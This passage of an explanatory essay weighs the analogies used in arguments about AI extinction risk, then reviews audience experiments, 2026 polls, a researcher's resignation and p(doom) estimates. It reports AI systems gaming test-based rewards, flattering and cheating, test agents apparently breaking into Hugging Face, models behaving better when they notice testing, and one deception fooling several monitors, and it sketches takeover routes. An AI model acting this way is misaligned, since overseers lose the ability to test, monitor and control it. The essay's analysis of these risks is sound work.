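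| What the process adjusts | Genes that build a learner | The network's own parameters | Goals can differ, but the human case is a poor guide to how much |
| Concept of the target | Missing from ancestral brains | Often present before assistant training | Goals can differ if training favours a neighbouring concept |
| Correction | None | Developers test, inspect and retrain | A large difference needs faults that developers miss or can't repair |
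| Desire for power | Often rewarded | Developers can penalise it | A disastrous difference needs a separate argument for power-seeking |
| Unused learning | Culture released a vast amount | No comparable reserve | A sudden change needs some other cause |

Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes exploded because it had used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers could learn nothing from those explosions about the risks of their own designs, but they would also have no reason to think their own cars were safe until they had tested them. Similarly, someone who rejects the evolution analogy completely still has to explain the flattery and cheating that developers have found in systems trained by gradient descent.

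## Do the comparisons with paperclips, ants, gorillas and conquest hold?

People arguing about AI draw comparisons with evolution, a genie, a builder on an anthill, an invading army, a Mars probe and the electricity supply. Some of these comparisons only explain an idea, but those meant as evidence for it have to meet a higher standard.

### What makes an analogy good evidence

An argument from analogy reasons that if two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, the other may have it too. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from 1934. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might relieve pain too, as morphine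 does, and tests on animals and then people proved him right.

Counting similarities is not enough to justify an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines of the same length to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally linked to the further feature in the familiar case, and that no essential difference break that link in the new case. Paul Bartha later relaxed the first condition to accept a strong correlation or a mathematical proof in place of a causal link. Schaumann's guess meets both versions of the test, since the curled tail and the pain relief both come from the way such drugs act on the nervous system.

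Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, suggested that pointed metal might also attract lightning, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." A comparison that only explains an idea doesn't need to pass Hesse's test. The paperclip story needs to pass only when somebody uses it to predict what real systems will do.

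### Genies, brooms and paperclips

King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then finds that he can't eat. His story, like those of the sorcerer's apprentice and the paperclip machine, involves a powerful servant that follows the words of a request and ignores the intention. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar failure without a servant. Its "Outcome Pump" is a time machine that keeps resetting the world until a specified outcome happens. A user who wants his mother out of a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and an explosion throws her body into the air. The machine has a button for users who regret their wishes, but it makes any future in which somebody presses the button extremely unlikely, which it could do by dropping a burning beam on the user as he reaches for it.

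Critics object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand what people meant. They argue that a machine that can't understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that can understand it just needs to be told to be friendly. Bostrom replies that understanding is not the same as caring. Swindlers, for example, understand their victims very well. Also, by the time programmers could ask a superintelligence how to make it care about people, they would already have built it. These replies show that a machine might understand people without caring about them, but they don't show that this is likely.

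A different objection is that nobody gives language models a single literal goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that the models probably also learn concepts such as honesty early in training. A current model asked for help with the burning building would not suggest an explosion. So the cause of the trouble in the fables is mostly missing when people converse with these models.

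This literalness is still present in training. A program that rewards an agent whenever its work passes a test is as literal as the Outcome Pump, because it gives the reward no matter how the agent passed. Such training probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The fables therefore illustrate fairly well how reinforcement learning can go wrong, although they are a poor guide to how language models read instructions.

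Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answer the paperclip story in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anybody let it run a factory. This is a good answer to the worry about a machine that is obviously literal-minded from the start, but it doesn't cover one that has learned which kinds of misbehaviour people notice. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as "a mere engineering problem". They think developers can handle it with testing and monitoring, and they expect better AI to help detect it.

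In the version Wiener retold, the apprentice is about to drown when his master comes home. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect companies and regulators to step in as the master does. The fourth link in the argument for catastrophe is that nobody will be able to, and a fable can't settle whether that is true.

Pinker groups the sorcerer's apprentice with other scares, including Pandora, Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. This is also an analogy, and it relies on a common cause, the public's appetite for frightening stories. That appetite helps explain why a warning spreads, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true. One could as easily list warnings that people ignored for too long, such as the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol.

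### Ants, gorillas and horses

A builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest need not hate ants. The project requires the ground, and keeping the ants alive is not one of its aims. People would die for the same reason in the scenario where solar panels replace farmland, so the comparison is sound evidence that indifference can be enough to kill.

The ant comparison is weak evidence about extinction. There are more than 14,000 known species of ant, and they still live on the ground that builders leave alone. Nobody knows whether their total numbers are falling, though some other insects have declined. By 2013, only half the bumblebee species recorded in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there. A builder also stops when the house is finished, so the comparison suggests extinction only if the AI's objective has no such stopping point.

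People often add that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace disagrees, because ants could do plenty for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving our kitchens before we put down poison. She argues that we don't make these bargains because we can't talk to ants, whereas an AI could talk to us. If she is right, the comparison fails Hesse's test, because the barrier that prevents trade with ants wouldn't exist between an AI and us.

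One answer is that even if ants understood an offer, we would need some way to know that they would keep their side of it. Another is that anybody with the technology to talk to ants could probably also build tiny robots that cleaned pipes better and stayed out of kitchens. A third is that European settlers could talk to the people whose land they wanted, traded with them for years, and often took the land anyway. Grace has shown that ants are a bad reason to rule out trade with an AI, but for these reasons trade might still be brief, or provide too little for people to live on.

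Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge that explanation in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people get it from technology. We differ very little from our distant ancestors biologically, but our tools make us practically superintelligent compared with them. If technology is the real cause, AI should make people more powerful, as earlier tools did.

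They are right that brains alone don't explain human dominance. But gorillas had sticks and stones for as long as we did and never developed technology, so a difference in minds must at least explain why humans could keep improving their tools. Their argument also depends on people continuing to contribute something when they work with AI. They accept that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its moves. They expect few important tasks to be like this, and anyone who thinks many will be will find the gorilla comparison more worrying.

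Gorillas also never had the chance to design, test or switch off people. Human activity has endangered mountain gorillas, but their population has recovered to more than a thousand because some people care about them and pay to protect them. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a weaker species' fate depends on a stronger one, but it doesn't show what the stronger one will do.

For thousands of years, horses could communicate with people well enough to work for them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because owners stopped breeding and feeding animals that tractors and lorries had replaced. Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that no law of economics guaranteed that horses would be kept from the glue factory. Anybody who lives only by selling their work can lose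 their living to a replacement in the same way. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, which protects them for as long as somebody enforces those rights.

### Conquest and invasive species

A survey of precedents, published online in January 2026 and written with extensive help from AI, lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical or biological cases. Its examples of takeover include Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the Normans in England and the Portuguese trading empire. In each case a small force took control of a much larger society, and the survey attributes this mainly to better planning, organisation and weapons.

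Those advantages only partly explain the conquests. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and in June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his soldiers. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor. When the Spaniards attacked again in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies fought beside them. Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but the empire had just been through a civil war, and European disease had probably reached it before he did.

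An AI would need substitutes for these things. The millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes could supply the numbers, and people it paid or deceived could be its allies. An engineered pathogen might replace smallpox. Each is possible, but each needs its own evidence, which the fall of Mexico can't provide.

The survey also selects cases in which the conquerors succeeded, so it can't show how often a small force with better technology wins. Norse settlers with iron weapons, for example, reached North America around the year 1000 and soon gave up, apparently in part because the local people outnumbered them. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europe and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. Defenders against a hostile AI might similarly have AI of their own.

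Conquest is also better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction. Many conquered peoples lost their land and independence, and disease and violence killed huge numbers of them, but millions of their descendants are alive. These peoples survived partly because the conquerors wanted workers and taxpayers, which an economy of machines would not need, and partly because the conquerors needed the same air, water and crops as the people they ruled.

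The survey's most useful case may be the East India Company, which gained power gradually rather than through a sudden invasion by a superior mind. It began as a trading firm and acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and the powers of a government. The same could happen if AI systems came to manage trade, finance and security, because whoever controls money and force tends to end up governing. But the British government could still overrule the company, and in 1858 it took over the company's territories, though for most Indians this meant only a different foreign ruler. People who hope to restrain AI are counting on having the power over it that the British government had over the company.

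Invasive species can do serious damage without a plan. The brown tree snake probably reached Guam in military cargo around the end of the Second World War, and it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had no defence against it. The snake is a reasonable comparison for software that copies itself faster than people can remove it. By a rough rule among ecologists, though, only about one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so the snake is roughly a one-in-a-hundred case. People can also defend themselves in ways the birds could not, such as by inspecting cargo and disconnecting computers.

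Textbook guidelines hold that several analogies for the same conclusion make a stronger case than one. That is true when each analogy adds something the others lack. In every conquest in the survey, the invaders arrived with an advantage and with aims that conflicted with those of the local people. Critics of the AI argument dispute that AI would have such an advantage or such aims, and more examples of conquest would not help to establish either premise.

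### Is there only one chance?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers can only approximate Martian landing conditions on Earth, so the first real test of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, was the landing itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues see the central difficulty as the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it. Unlike humanity in this scenario, a space agency can try again after a failure.

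The book also compares AI to nuclear reactors. Physicists describe a chain reaction by the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, while at 0.99 it almost dies out, so operators know exactly which threshold they must not cross. Nobody has such a number for AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who reviewed the book, writes that the history of reactors made success with AI on the first try look increasingly hard to him.

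But first attempts sometimes succeed. In 2012, NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered crane, a sequence engineers had been unable to rehearse in full on Earth. It worked because they understood the physics. The engineering cases therefore support only the claim that first attempts tend to fail when people don't understand what they are building. According to the book, AI developers understand far less than rocket engineers do.

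People can also learn from failures of weaker systems, such as the Hugging Face incident, if later failures resemble them. This may be harder with AI than in spaceflight, because an AI, unlike a probe, might notice that it is being tested and behave better.

Adler considers whether developers could get more than one attempt at alignment by detecting a failure and switching the system off before it can escape. The standard reply is that the detection scheme then has to work the first time, and Adler is torn about this. Detection could still reduce the risk, just as a reserve parachute makes skydiving far safer even though it also has to open the first time it is needed. If each parachute fails once in a thousand jumps, independently of the other, both fail once in a million. Safeguards against an AI might not fail independently, however, because a system that could deceive one monitor might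 deceive the rest by the same method.

### Electricity and other reassuring comparisons

Narayanan and Kapoor's main comparison is with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for the same reason, which would give institutions time to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

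The cause in this comparison is the slowness of organisations, and there is some evidence that it applies to AI too. Narayanan observes in a September 2026 note that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need software engineers and have sped up only moderately.

Critics think the comparison goes too far. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival expectation that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and could then compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories they powered, AI might do much of the reorganising itself.

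In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the comparison could break down. He defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In the September note, he adds that a fully closed loop of this kind could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and he suggests regulating it. He still thinks outside bottlenecks would limit the results.

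The comparison with electricity has a more basic weakness as a guide to catastrophe, because it is about how quickly customers adopt a technology, and a dangerous system might never reach a customer. OpenAI was running internal tests on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gave no protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their argument, also compare AI accidents with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, partly because a reactor accident harms people nearby, who can punish whoever allowed it. The comparison works for a faulty medical program or a self-driving car, but less well for software that spreads across the internet, where the harm can fall on another company or country.

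Narayanan and Kapoor also compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out a collision after further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the same sense, because the true risk may be zero and research could reveal this. But astronomers had an orbit to measure and seven years to measure it, and they took the 2 per cent chance seriously until they had ruled out a collision.

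### How a comparison steers policy

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI and describes what each one draws policymakers' attention to. A few of the comparisons follow.

| AI is like... | What policymakers then attend to |
|---|---|
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Autocomplete | Bias, mimicry and fundamental limits |
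| Electricity | Wide use across industries, and who benefits |
| A nuclear weapon | Races between states and the spread of the technology |
| An alien | Deception and behaviour nobody can understand |

Such framing can matter in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool, which suggests copying. Others compared it to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, to suggest that the training was lawful. But the influence of framing is limited. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured public-health measures more than those who read about it as a "beast" did, but most people in both groups still preferred law-and-order measures.

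Maas thinks a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a metaphor used as a label, but an analogy used as evidence leads to a conclusion about the world, which can be false.

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) blames broken metaphors for both the panic over rogue machines and the utopian hype. Its example is President Trump's speech at the United Nations in September 2026, where he proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it, wins. The new name presents the technology as a prize, but a race for superintelligence makes sense only if the winner can control it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

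Different comparisons lead to conflicting policies. People who compare AI to invaders or nuclear weapons will want a few closely supervised organisations to hold the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, want to spread it widely so that nobody gains too much power and defenders have good tools. They acknowledge that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong, while concentrating AI would make ordinary abuses of power worse if they are right. Maas suggests asking what each comparison leaves out. The electricity comparison leaves out the possibility that a technology could act against its operators, and the conquest comparison leaves out the years in which people design, train and test the AI.

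## How do audiences respond, and do the warnings mislead them?

Comparisons with electricity or conquest may influence what people think about AI. Only tests on real audiences can show how much, and researchers have now run several. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post that made the extinction argument got more than 100 million views, and pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks.

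### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer that editorial. Many critics share the editors' worry that fear of a distant catastrophe makes people less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing was similar across topics.

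In a February 2024 experiment, reading about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A larger experiment in June found a rise of 0.25 points, so both effects were small. Reading about extinction did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in February. Those ratings also rose in June, but the increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

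The best evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms came from an experiment in May. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in June. Participants also still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

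Five headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage, and the experiments measured individuals' opinions, while critics are often worried about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on governments and funders as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the charge of distraction largely unsupported there too, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside the extinction debate. This is only partly reassuring, since that attention might have grown faster without the competition.

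In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) suspect a subtler effect, that treating AI's course as more or less fixed narrows the policies people consider. They argue that three camps do this, based on MIRI's *The Problem*, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. But one text per camp is weak evidence, and none of it concerns what legislators did. MIRI also asks governments to halt AI development, which would make little sense if it thought AI's course was fixed.

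### Which messages work?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 American adults which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and even among people aged 18 to 24 they ranked only fourth of the six themes.

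Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Those explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them. The test also compared messages only with one another, so a message that ranked last might still have persuaded someone who saw it alone. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

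Some people may need a concrete example before the larger danger seems real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. All of them liked a sequence that began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raised future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure how many people such a message would win over, but the result fits the finding that messages that open with extinction do badly.

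*Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot that looks more encouraging for direct warnings. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. However, people who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing separate groups and found much smaller changes.

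In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which also asked those who disagreed for their reasons. Many thought other threats were more pressing. About 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9 per cent said that people would keep AI under control, which contradicts the fourth link in the chain.

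### Why experts disagree

Specialists are a more demanding audience, but many of them have never encountered the full argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

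Sixty-three per cent of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help. It might, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Only about one invited expert in ten replied, and the sample contained roughly ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Although many were unfamiliar with these ideas, 77 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

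### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, but insisted that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Readers could easily confuse the two statements,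 although Coxon's deadline was about four years away and Hubinger's was ten.

More senior people had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who complained about OpenAI's safety culture when he left in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril.

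Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of development and admit more outside observers. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, dismissed the warnings.

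Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the post's reach. Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so they were more receptive to criticism of AI companies. The post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. In a related process, people copy one another instead of judging for themselves. Suppose everyone's private judgement is right 60 per cent of the time. If the first two people endorse a claim, a third who doubts it has reason to go along with them, and so does everyone after that, so later endorsements add no information. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence for or against the warning.

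The advocacy group Public Citizen noted that Coxon's posts also cited recent incidents in which AI systems had got into outside computers, whereas Leike had no such example in 2024.

### Opinion before and after

YouGov has the longest-running poll question, which asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were concerned, 19 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat. The total was 43 per cent in YouGov's November 2023 poll and 36 per cent a year later, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported that it rose again during 2025. The wording is ambiguous, since someone may be very concerned about extinction and still think it improbable.

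In 2026, other pollsters asked about human survival in different words. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes a poll of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm. The newest poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

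| Poll | What it asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2026 | How concerned are you that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| *The Argument*, 29 May to 3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Blue Rose Research, 9 September | Will advanced AI eventually threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely |
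| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The table's figures of 27 and 73 per cent are not comparable enough to show a rise, because a threat to survival is a much weaker idea than extinction, and "concerned" is as ambiguous here as in YouGov's question. The Blue Rose figures are dated one day after Coxon resigned, so if people answered by then, few had much time to react, although a journalist described the figures as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had already criticised Blue Rose in March for leading questions about AI.

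Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the episode. In September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The episode doesn't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general, though it may have changed what they fear most.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2023. Polls three years apart can't isolate the effect of one post, but they do suggest that extinction is becoming a partisan subject. Support for precautions is broader. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent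 safety standards even if this slowed development.

Before September, few voters cared enough about AI for it to affect their vote. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Although 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only about 2 per cent of all voters polled both thought so and listed AI. Some may have said extinction was likely because it sounded like the right answer, without really believing it. Others may have believed it but seen nothing that they or their representatives could do.

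### Who gains from the warnings?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says that technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists now accept that the people who make AI must know best how dangerous it is.

Ball is more convincing about the coverage than about where the story came from. Wiener published his warning in 1960 and Bostrom his in 2003, long before any company had such a product to sell. But being able to train language models doesn't make someone an expert on pandemics, warfare or the resilience of societies, and reporters seldom ask Coxon's former colleagues how they know about those subjects.

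In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggests several ways that companies can profit from warnings of doom. Frightened governments might pass rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. The warnings also draw attention away from privacy violations and exploited workers, and they work as advertising, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone seems capable of replacing employees. The White House had made a similar charge in October 2025, when it accused Anthropic of fearmongering, as eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) reported.

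The charge about regulation is stronger for some rules than for others. An expensive licence for every AI developer would protect the largest companies, whereas a pause on training the most powerful models would hurt them first. The warnings also have a drawback as advertising, since few customers want a product that its makers have no plan to control. The companies do not seem to have won much goodwill either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

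In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) considers it "too glib" to explain people's views on AI risk by self-interest. He points out that many worried researchers have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and that sceptics have a greater interest in staying alive than in any money they stand to make. This defends people who resign better than it defends executives who warn about AI and keep building it.

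Bad motives wouldn't make the warnings false. *Why They Disagree* records one speaker who attributes the whole debate to men's anxiety about losing status to cleverer machines. Even if that were true, it wouldn't be evidence about the machines. LaBossiere accepts this point. He thinks the people giving the warnings may be lying, right or sincerely mistaken. If they are right, he would stop their work, as a town would stop a resident's hobby that might blow up the neighbourhood. He would do the same if nobody could be sure whether they were mistaken. So a critic who suspects the warnings are a sales technique can want stricter limits than many of the people who issue them.

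### Rogue machines or dangerous people?

Sebastian Benthall complains that the warnings don't name a precise danger. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

For a town by a river, the hazard might be a 1 per cent yearly chance of a flood, the exposure £10 million of houses, and the vulnerability the 30 per cent of their value that a flood would destroy. Multiplied together, these give a risk of £30,000 a year. In the warnings about AI, the exposure is everyone alive, but the hazard is just "AI", and people rarely spell out the vulnerability. Benthall argues that if the story involves an engineered virus, the immediate hazard is the virus, which virologists know more about than AI researchers do. Anyone who takes that story seriously should be just as eager to invest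 in public health.

This is good advice about viruses, whoever makes them. It is harder to apply to an AI that chooses its own methods, because an AI denied one weapon could try others. Benthall recognises that Hinton and others fear domination by machines more than any particular weapon. Benthall would give the question of machine domination to researchers who study how societies resist domination. They could examine, for example, how easily people could sabotage an AI's supplies of energy and components. RAND's work on extinction scenarios was a start on this kind of research, but none of it appeared in the warnings that spread in September.

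Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks the public is wrong to focus on AI itself as the threat. He is much more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill one another. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity, and if one didn't, he expects other powerful AIs to help people. But under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't imply such values, and the helpful AIs would have to be both loyal and strong enough. His fear of misuse is the better part of his case because it needs neither assumption.

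Warnings about rogue AI do not appear to have crowded out the fear of misuse. In a late-September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

Nielsen also thinks the emphasis on rogue AI does damage, though for a different reason. Many people find a machine rebellion implausible, and when they reject it they tend to dismiss every other existential risk from AI too. He thinks the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would give anyone who could use it. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-behaved system would refuse, but somebody could remove its safeguards or build a system without any. So Nielsen worries that some alignment work makes things worse by bringing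 dangerous abilities sooner without making the world better able to withstand them.

Field's survey is consistent with the first part of this. Experts who saw AI as a tool without goals also tended to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, although people could cause a catastrophe by misusing a tool. But a campaign that covered only misuse could also mislead people, who might conclude that the most powerful systems would be safe with a few trustworthy owners. Those systems would still be dangerous if their owners couldn't control them.

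### What a p(doom) tells people

Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" was repeated more widely than any argument for it. It is unusually clear for such an estimate because it specifies human extinction within ten years. Many others leave out the outcome, the period or both. The best-known expert figure is a median of 5 per cent from a survey of machine-learning researchers. It covers what Hoes and Gilardi call "outcomes such as human extinction" and is conditional on AI having already reached human level.

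Different assumptions about what p(doom) measures can make people who agree seem to disagree. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone if they do. One assumes it is built and gives a p(doom) of 20 per cent. The other multiplies the two numbers and gives 10 per cent. A third might say 30 per cent, meaning the risk if nobody took any precautions.

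Even a well-defined estimate rests on little evidence. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened and adjust their methods, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. According to Ball, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton has also called all such numbers wild guesses. The two remarks are compatible, because a guess can be reasonable without being accurate.

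A rough estimate of a risk can still be informative if it is far from the acceptable level. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is about 1 per cent a year. American regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one in 10,000, and such damage would usually kill nobody. If Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the level regulators accept for a reactor core. Anyone who thinks the estimate is a million times too high can reasonably ignore the comparison, and some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, put the risk at practically zero.

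A single number also doesn't show where people disagree. Because doubts about the five links compound, someone who gives each link a 63 per cent chance arrives at a p(doom) of 10 per cent, while someone who gives each 90 per cent arrives at 59 per cent. Their estimates are far apart, though both consider every link more likely than not. Another person might also arrive at 10 per cent by accepting four links completely and giving the remaining one a one in ten chance. A single experiment testing that link could change this person's mind.
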